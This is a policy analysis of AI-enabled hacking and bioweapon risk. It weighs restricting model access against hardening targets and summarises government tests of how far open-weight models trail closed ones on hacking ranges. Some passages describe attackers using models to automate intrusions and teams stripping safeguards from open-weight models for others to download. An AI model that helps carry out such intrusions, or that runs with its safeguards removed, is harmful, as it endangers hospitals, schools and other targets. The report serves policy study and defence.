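# Security threats from AI: what restriction can prevent and what hardening can prevent

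## The threats and the two ways of answering them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can help people break into computer systems, and it may help them make biological weapons. Governments and companies can respond to these threats in two broad ways, restriction and hardening. Restriction limits who can develop, obtain or use an AI capability, through measures ranging from a ban on exporting advanced chips to a company serving only vetted customers. Hardening changes the targets of attack so that attacks fail more often or do less damage. For example, a hospital can patch its software and back up its records. Hardening is one part of resilience, a society's ability to withstand, absorb and recover from harm.

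Most participants in the debate want some restriction and some hardening. They disagree about how much restriction can achieve, especially when it is unilateral, meaning one state or company holds back while others have no obligation to do the same.

### Hacking and biological attack

In a cyberattack, the attackers usually choose a target, look for a vulnerability (a software flaw they can exploit), use it to get in, and then steal, lock or destroy what they find. In a ransomware attack, they scramble the victim's files and demand payment to restore them. AI models can now carry out parts of an attack. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, judged models to be particularly good at finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious code. In the final of a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one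 AI system working alone found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still could not say whether AI had made cyberattacks more numerous or more severe overall, because better detection may also increase the number of recorded attacks. Official warnings have since become more urgent. In June, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat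 Tracker* (2026) reported that "agentic" activity, in which an AI system carries out a series of steps by itself, had crossed a significant threshold. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed in December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

With biological weapons, AI mainly supplies knowledge. Someone who wants to release a dangerous pathogen still has to obtain materials and equipment and carry out difficult laboratory work. Models can explain procedures, diagnose what went wrong, and provide some of the practical know-how that people normally learn in the lab. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

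It is harder to establish how much such help would benefit a real attacker. Researchers measure uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with other available tools, such as internet search. They mostly test people on harmless stand-in tasks, because experiments with real weapons could break laws and treaties. One such study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help, while earlier studies, which used weaker models and small samples, found little or no help. Several large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

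The evidence for AI-assisted hacking includes real intrusions, while the evidence for AI-assisted biological attack comes from tests. Criminals attack computer systems constantly and most of the harm is limited, whereas a single contagious pathogen could spread far beyond where it was released.

### Criminals, terrorists and hostile states

Criminals mostly want money and go where defences are weak. *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on AI-automated attacks by the ransomware group 3AM, with schools among the targets. Terrorists want the damage itself. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that small groups of this kind may be more willing than states to attack critical infrastructure, because they have less to fear from retaliation. Hostile states have more money, patience and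 skilled people than criminals or terrorists. Computer Weekly lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the states that worry Western agencies.

A measure that stops one kind of attacker may do little against another. When an AI company closes a criminal's account, the criminal may have no equally good alternative, but a state that loses access can train its own model, steal one or assign human hackers to the job. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA obstruct a lone individual far more than a government with its own laboratories. Threats of retaliation, by contrast, may deter a government but not a terrorist group.

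The categories overlap. AI developers have caught groups with links to states using their commercial models, so controls on those models also inconvenience some state hackers. Criminals may also become able to carry out attacks that once required a state's resources. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026), an article on Google's findings, describes both criminal and state-sponsored attackers using AI to automate and scale up their work.

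### Frontier, closed and open-weight models

The effect of a restriction depends heavily on how people get access to a model. A model consists of its weights, the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's servers, so the developer can impose access controls, which are rules and checks on who may use the model and for what. The developer can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Attackers can run it unobserved on their own machines and remove the safeguards its developer built in, and the developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

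Theft or a leak can turn a closed model into an open one. Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request, as Bernardi and colleagues note.

A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. It loses that status when better models arrive, but it does not become less dangerous. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it can still do so when ten stronger models exist, and by then an open-weight model may have the same ability. The capability lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed frontier model and its first appearance in an open-weight model.

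### Where each measure acts

Bernardi and colleagues give the debate a useful map. They trace harm from AI along a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harmful event follows, and that event has a wider impact. Their "capability-modifying interventions" act on development and diffusion. These are restrictions, in the main. "Adaptation" takes as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread, and acts on the remaining steps. It has three forms:

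- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, or limits its first effects.
- Remedy reduces the damage that follows a success.

The division has been compared to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and adapt to the warming that happens anyway. Defence corresponds closely to hardening, and so does remedy when it means preparing the target beforehand. Avoidance is more mixed, since it includes prosecuting hackers and also screening DNA orders, which limits access to a material but does not restrict AI.

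In November 2026, a suspected ransomware attack forced the University Hospital of Guadeloupe to postpone surgeries, suspend some cancer treatments and go back to pen and paper (Antoniuk, 2026, *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*). It was unclear who was behind the attack, and the case illustrates the harm ransomware does to a hospital without providing evidence that AI played a part. The table follows an imagined attack of the same kind in which a criminal gang does use AI.

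| Step | What happens | A measure that acts there | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can find flaws in hospital software | The company or a government stops the training, or keeps that ability out of the model | Restriction |
| Diffusion | The gang gets access to the model | The developer guards the weights, vets customers and bans the gang's account | Restriction |
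| Use | The gang has the model write deceptive emails to staff and probe the network | The hospital takes staff contact details off public pages; police forces pursue the gang across borders | Avoidance |
| Initial harm | The gang gets in and locks the patient records | The hospital installs patches (software changes that remove vulnerabilities), trains staff to spot false emails and limits who can open sensitive files | Defence |
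| Impact | Operations stop and patients go without treatment | The hospital restores records from copies the gang could not reach, and staff follow a rehearsed plan for working on paper | Remedy |

If the gang switches to an open-weight model, the account ban no longer stops it, but the patched server is still protected against that flaw. A hospital that cannot patch quickly, however, benefits from anything that keeps the tool from the gang for a few more months. A hospital's security can also depend on its suppliers. In Guadeloupe, investigators were examining whether the hackers had entered through an IT supplier that attackers had reportedly compromised months earlier.

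If the attacker is a hostile state instead of the gang, arrest warrants and account bans are much less effective. Backups of the hospital's records are still useful and may matter more, since a state that wants disruption has no reason to sell the hospital the key to decrypt its files.

The further upstream a measure acts, the more legitimate use it tends to block along with the harmful use, so measures near the top of the table have a drawback that those near the bottom mostly avoid. For example, a model that cannot find software flaws is no use to the gang or to the hospital's own security staff. Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*.

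### The main positions

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), a safety researcher and two technology executives, favour long-term nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. They would do this by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. For rival states they rely on deterrence, with each power expecting the others to sabotage any bid it makes for AI dominance.

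Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, replies that denying access to an AI capability indefinitely would be ineffective and invasive. She supports short delays, provided that governments and companies prepare defences in the time before the capability becomes common, which she calls the "adaptation buffer".

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan prioritize resilience over strict nonproliferation, which they consider more burdensome and less effective. They want public investment in institutions that cannot defend themselves well, including hospitals and schools.

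Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants governments to preserve the option of restraining AI development, under international rules that rivals can verify. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips and running it only a few, so preventing the training is much easier than containing the finished model. The case for restraint rests on more than the threats of hacking and pathogens. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also fear that people will lose control of powerful AI systems, a threat that hardening a hospital does not address.

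### Three claims about restriction

Critics of restriction often run together three claims: that it cannot eliminate the risk, that it cannot reduce the risk, and that it costs more than it is worth. Some invented figures help to pull them apart. Suppose that gangs attack 200 hospitals a year, that one attempt in ten succeeds, and that each success costs $5 million. The expected yearly loss is the product of the three:

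200 × 0.1 × $5 million = $100 million

If a restriction takes away the tools that half the gangs need, and those gangs have no substitute, attempts fall to 100 and the loss falls to $50 million. If hardening then halves the success rate, the loss falls to $25 million.

The claim that restriction cannot eliminate risk means that some loss will always remain. A single remaining route, such as a foreign developer who releases comparable weights, is enough to prove it. This premise alone settles very little, and Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan, and Barnett all reason from some version of it to reach different conclusions. Toner would use the delay that restriction creates, Kapoor and Narayanan would spend on resilience, and Barnett would make the restraint global.

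If restriction cannot reduce risk, the loss stays at $100 million. Showing this takes much stronger evidence, because every gang that loses one tool must find another just as good, just as soon. Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim this, and they allow that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Bernardi and colleagues argue that restrictions will become less feasible as more developers can afford to train capable models, and they want adaptation to complement restrictions.

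A restriction is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh its harms and it does more net good than the same effort put into hardening. In the example, the $50 million it saves has to outweigh the research it prevents, the security tools it takes from defenders and the powers it gives governments. Whether a restriction is worthwhile therefore depends on more than how much risk it removes. The answer also varies with the type of restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan direct their argument that the harms outweigh the benefits at lasting, strict nonproliferation. They call export controls on chips a modest intervention and see some merit in testing models before release.

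The case for restriction also varies with the threat. Anderljung and Hazell would generally try downstream measures first. They think limits on capabilities are most justified when the possible harm is especially large, when other measures do not work well enough alone, and when the limit can single out harmful uses. A contagious weapon meets the first condition more clearly than ransomware does, because one successful attack could outweigh years of ordinary losses. That severity also makes any risk that remains after restriction harder to accept.

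## Why one country's restraint leaves risk behind

Four steps lead to the conclusion that one country's restraint cannot eliminate the risk:

1. Several companies and states can build a model with a given dangerous capability.
2. One of them declines to build it or keeps it from the public, and the others have no obligation to follow.
3. An attacker needs the capability from only one source.
4. Some risk of attack therefore remains.

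The reasoning is valid, but its premise is not always true. When a capability first appears, only one developer may have it, and that developer's restraint removes the risk until another catches up.

Attackers may have sources of hacking ability beyond the frontier models. In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier stresses the importance of the harness, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and directs its work. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. A company in Prague then used a smaller, cheaper model and a better harness to reproduce the few hacking abilities that outsiders could check.

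One source can also supply many attackers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and put the result online, where people without those skills can download it. Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

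### The arithmetic of several sources

Suppose that n developers have the capability and that each has the same chance p, over a year, of letting it reach an attacker. A developer might serve a customer it should have refused, lose the weights to a thief, or publish them. The chance that at least one source reaches an attacker is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that a given developer lets nothing through. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n developers let nothing through, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one lets something through. The formula assumes independence, meaning a leak at one developer does not change the chance of a leak at another.

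The figures below are invented for illustration. There are five developers, and one of them abstains.

| Situation | Risk with all five | Risk after one abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer has a 10% chance of a leak | 41% | 34% |
| The one that abstains had a 30% chance, the other four 10% each | 54% | 34% |
| One of the other four publishes the weights | 100% | 100% |

The value of restraint thus ranges from zero to 20 percentage points, depending on which country abstains and what the others do. In the middle row, the country that abstains was careless, so its exit helps a lot.

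Real developers' risks are not independent. If the only danger were a flaw in a supplier's software that exposed every developer at once, the risk would be 10% whether there were five developers or four. One developer's restraint may also change the risk at the others. If the abstainer's customers move to the remaining four, and the extra business raises each one's chance of a leak from 10% to 13%, the total risk is 43%, slightly higher than before anyone abstained. If the four instead follow the abstainer's example and cut their chances to 8% each, the total falls to 28%.

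Anthropic applies the pessimistic version of this reasoning to itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem" in which one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak protections. The world could end up less safe as a result, because the least careful developers would set the pace. An earlier version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company will not commit to following those recommendations alone. Anthropic sells frontier models, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

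### Why the least cautious actor decides

Even when every developer means well, one may still go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider several agents who can each take some action alone, such as publishing a discovery, and who each want to do so only if it would benefit everyone. Each agent has to estimate that benefit, and the estimates contain random errors. The agent with the highest estimate may wrongly judge the action beneficial and take it, even if all the others hold back.

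The chance that at least one agent wrongly acts follows the same formula, with p now standing for the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one. In their example, the action has a true value of −1 and the errors in agents' estimates have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent makes this mistake about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about half.

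Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than good, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

Open-weight models fit this pattern closely because a developer cannot undo a decision to publish, and even a careful developer may publish eventually. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access, and released the full weights once its safety evaluations were complete. The staged release shows restraint by a Chinese company and gave testers time, but in the end anyone could download the weights.

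Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents could share their evidence, defer to a vote, or require a higher estimated value before acting alone. Under one set of assumptions, two agents should each act only if they estimate the value to be above 0.54, and with four agents the threshold rises to 1. A law can also take the decision away from individuals. But national laws leave the same problem between countries, because the country that judges the action most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

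An international agreement could solve this, but if every country must sign it, a single government that misjudges its value can block it.

The model probably overstates the danger by assuming that developers' errors are independent. Developers read much of the same research, so a group of them is less likely to include one who is far too optimistic. But the model also assumes that everyone cares only about the common good, which probably understates the danger, because developers earn money and prestige from releasing models. Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that mavericks have often been right, as many people think Daniel Ellsberg was when he leaked the Pentagon Papers. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

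### What partial restraint can achieve

Unilateral restriction may still help by delaying a leak. If the invented figures in the table's first row stay the same every year, a leak within ten years is almost certain with either five developers or four. But if one of the five developers holds back, the average wait before the first leak grows from about 2.4 years to 2.9. Schneier thinks any ban on a model only delays the problem, but he accepts that a delay could be useful if people used it to work out what to do.

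Sources also usually differ in quality, which the formula doesn't account for. If the strongest developer abstains, attackers may have to use a model that fails at a difficult step. An expert can probably work around the failure, but a novice may not be able to.

Restriction can also reduce the number of attackers, even when an open-weight alternative exists. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, so they expect most of the risk at the frontier to come from well-resourced actors. If so, cutting off easy access to a comparable closed model would still stop some criminals.

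### Marginal risk

The right way to judge a restriction is to compare the risk without it to the risk that remains with it. The difference is a marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as the extra risk to society from such a model, compared with closed models, older technology or some other baseline.

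Their method starts by naming the threat and the likely attackers. An analyst then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

They judged the marginal risk to be low for one of their two examples, automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had used such tools for years. They judged it to be higher for the other, sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and many of the models could run on a phone. The judgement about software flaws concerned the models of early 2024 and is now much less convincing. They also assumed that defenders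 would keep better access to the tools and would invest in using them.

How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Under such a rule, a company may weaken its safeguards when a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker ones, on the grounds that this adds little to the total risk. OpenAI adds the condition that it would keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to back this up (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

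Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply the rule reliably. A company can rarely see all of a rival's safeguards, and it may overestimate what the rival's model can do. Even if it judges both correctly, total risk may still rise, because some harms grow with the number of users and because an attacker can combine two models with different strengths.

Small increases in risk also add up. In an example from the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, and together they raise it by 10%. If every new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts this moving baseline with a fixed one, such as the technology of 2023. Anthropic uses this kind of fixed baseline in its threshold for new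 biological and chemical weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cautions that fixed standards could hold a developer back while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

In the first row of the table, any one of the five developers would remove only seven percentage points of risk by abstaining alone, but if all five abstained, they would remove all 41. Marginal risk is therefore the right measure of what one actor's restraint achieves by itself, but it is a poor guide to what the group should do.

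### One chokepoint and growing controls

To eliminate the risk, restriction would have to close every remaining source. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should not try. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is very hard to get around. They write that AI has no equivalent requirement and that rival states can match frontier capabilities within months.

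*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary, argues that a group of exporters can deny a technology to others only if it controls something that nobody else can supply. Advanced chips come closest to meeting this condition, but smugglers move them across borders, and better algorithms can reduce the number a developer needs.

A government that insisted on permanent denial would have to keep adding controls. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to restrict open-weight models, then restrict access to capable closed ones, and require a licence before each release. They ask supporters of denial where the controls would stop, and whether they would also cover the movement of researchers between countries. A government that wants only a few months' delay can stop much earlier.

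They also call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be greater in a country that had neglected its defences. Defenders of restriction can answer that governments may guard chips, weights and customer access at once, but these layers tend to fail together. Once a comparable model is public, guarding the original weights and vetting the original developer's customers achieve little. Hospitals' defences fail more independently, because a break-in at one hospital leaves the backups at another intact unless the two share a supplier.

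Kapoor and Narayanan use three marks to judge how "extraordinary" an intervention is:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect and that nobody has yet demonstrated. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative could deal with the risk.
- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools someone else might misuse.
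- It bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention need not have all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The marks help in comparing measures, though they also apply to some that Kapoor and Narayanan favour. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, is precautionary and burdens suppliers who intend no harm. It is easier to accept because it is narrow, a feature not on the list.

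The historical examples offer mixed support for the prediction that controls keep growing. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that, in its original form, would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also gave up most of its 1990s restrictions on encryption software. But terrorism with dynamite helped expand the FBI's surveillance, which the country accepted.

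### When milder remedies may fail

The essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) admires Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI is a "normal" technology, whose dangers society can manage much as it managed those of earlier inventions. But he has doubts, because no earlier invention could improve itself. If AI systems build better AI systems, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than laws and institutions can adjust. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he also argues that AI has emergent abilities, which even its developers do not foresee, and that this justifies government action to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

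This is a serious challenge to relying on hardening, because it is difficult to prepare for an attack nobody has imagined. A government that holds back a new model for testing might discover the danger first. The argument is strongest when a domestic company is the first to develop an unexpected ability, because attackers then cannot get it elsewhere. It weakens as foreign developers catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan also object that Thompson does not say which measures he has in mind, so nobody can weigh their drawbacks.

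Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, imagines in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if the United States had banned nuclear research, scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery. Soon some of the few people who want mass destruction, whatever the consequences for themselves, would have been able to cause it.

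Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world moves far enough away from its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people have widely varying motives. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a drop of more than 50% in global economic output lasting over a decade.

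Bostrom compares two technologies that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to use. If the result is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it is a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He writes that greater caution by one actor "would do basically nothing" about a threat of this type.

Even a large cut in the number of attackers may reduce the risk only slightly. In the earlier hospital example, halving the number of attacks halved the expected loss. Suppose instead that 100 groups try to release such a pathogen, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, and with 50 groups it is still 92%. Allowing for uncertainty about how destructive the technology would be, Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people with such motives would cut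 this type of risk by only 5% or 10%.

He identifies two general remedies, extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He describes a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software watches for suspicious acts. This system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He sets aside almost all of the case against such measures. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should confidently reject it.

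In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson doubts the related claim that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He has seen no data series showing that small groups are growing steadily more destructive, and he warns against basing policy on extreme cases. The absence of a trend is reassuring about gradual change, but it is weak evidence against the risk of a sudden discovery.

The hypothesis also allows for milder measures. Bostrom thinks slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones can help, even if every possible invention will arrive eventually. While only certain laboratories can use a dangerous technique, screening their staff more closely could reduce the risk and give governments time to prepare. A period of vulnerability ends if protection becomes good and cheap enough. The case for drastic global control is therefore strongest for a weapon that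 small groups can make and no affordable defence can stop. An engineered pathogen might fit that description if AI made it easy enough to produce and detection, vaccines and protective equipment failed to keep up.

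## How quickly a dangerous capability spreads

When one developer holds back a dangerous capability, the benefit lasts until attackers can get that capability elsewhere. For hacking, recent estimates put open-weight models about four to seven months behind the best closed models. The lag is short partly because catching up costs much less than leading.

### Rising costs at the frontier, falling costs behind it

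Training the world's best AI model usually takes more computing power than training its predecessors did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 21 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Its more speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is 500 trillion trillion, about 24 times as many. The computing capacity that new chips add worldwide each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

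Matching a capability costs less than reaching it first. Researchers find training methods that get more out of each operation, and chip makers sell faster chips. Latecomers can read published research and may train on the outputs of stronger models. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3.3 trillion trillion operations to train, less than a sixth of GPT-4's total. It scores 133 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. The computing needed to reach GPT-4's level therefore fell by more than 80% in the 21 months between the two releases.

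Running a model at a given level of capability also gets cheaper. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

Attackers who download an open-weight model pay only to run it. Falling training costs still matter, because they increase the number of developers who could publish a model with the dangerous capability.

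### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner uses these two cost trends to distinguish two kinds of policy. A policy with a frontier target covers whichever models are the most capable at the time, so a government can concentrate on the few companies that own enormous computing clusters. A policy with a fixed-capability target covers every model that can do a particular thing, such as help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. Under that policy, the government has more models and developers to watch every year.

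For misuse, the relevant target is usually a fixed level of capability, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the job. Toner compares this to an imaginary version of nuclear technology in which a bomb needs less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. Controls on it would become more invasive and less effective over time. At first, inspectors could watch only large uranium stocks and advanced enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

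Toner considers export controls on chips useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build frontier training clusters, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

The idea of a fixed capability fits pathogens better than it fits hacking. The skill a model needs to hack a hospital depends on the hospital's defences, so a model that succeeded last year may fail after they improve. Some people therefore argue that the frontier still matters, because defenders can use each new model to protect against the previous generation. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases. Human bodies change far more slowly than software, so a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen stays dangerous unless vaccines, detection or controls on materials improve.

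### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

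The first test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as attacking a website or working out how a program operates without seeing its source code. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 normally required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

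The second test used The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network). The model starts with access to a company's network of about 20 machines and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did much worse, falling below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

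AISI combined these results into a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025. It gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges. AISI also could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because they could not sustain a long plan.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On narrow tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 70 DeepSeek runs of the long attack for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs help only if the failures are partly due to chance, not if the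 model lacks a skill that the attack requires.

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The table compares the results CAISI (2026) published for The Last Ones with those AISI published in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

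| Model | Release | Access | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open-weight | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open-weight | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US models at the time of the Kimi K3 test | By July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | Up to 7 |

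Kimi K3 got slightly further than a closed model from February but not as far as one from April, which suggests a lag of about five months. It was also more than 11 steps behind the leading models at the time. The gap in ability was large despite the short lag because in the spring Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the biggest advances AISI had ever recorded.

Kimi K3 was weaker still at writing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench tests this skill on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top US models averaged 76%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The leading US models achieved the most serious outcome, an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine,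 for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. A possible explanation, according to The Decoder, is that Kimi K3 may have learned from the outputs of Claude, which blocks advanced hacking requests.

In October, Epoch AI estimated a slightly longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking ability that combines several tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places that between GPT-5.4, released in March, which scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, which scored 162. The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

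Estimates of the lag also depend on what counts as catching up. On its index of general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as caught up once the closed model's lead was no longer statistically significant. The lag grew to six months if the open-weight model had to score higher. Estimates also vary with the skills tested. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on a broad suite of tests, while AISI found a lag of five months on narrow hacking tasks.

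Epoch AI thinks its general figure may understate the true lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public tests. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so a capability may exist for some time before outsiders can measure it.

### The open-weight model that matched Mythos 5

AISI cautioned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the spring's jump in ability. By December, one open-weight model had reached that level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newer open-weight model with a closed Anthropic model from June on three new ranges that had stronger security than The Last Ones.

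*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three ranges. The first, Doing Life, imitates a small company that follows basic security guidance and has antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, so the defences did not reliably stop either model. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no passwords and can reach only a deliberately vulnerable website. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21.

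Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts each. Its builders did not deliberately include an attack route, and a security review had not found one.

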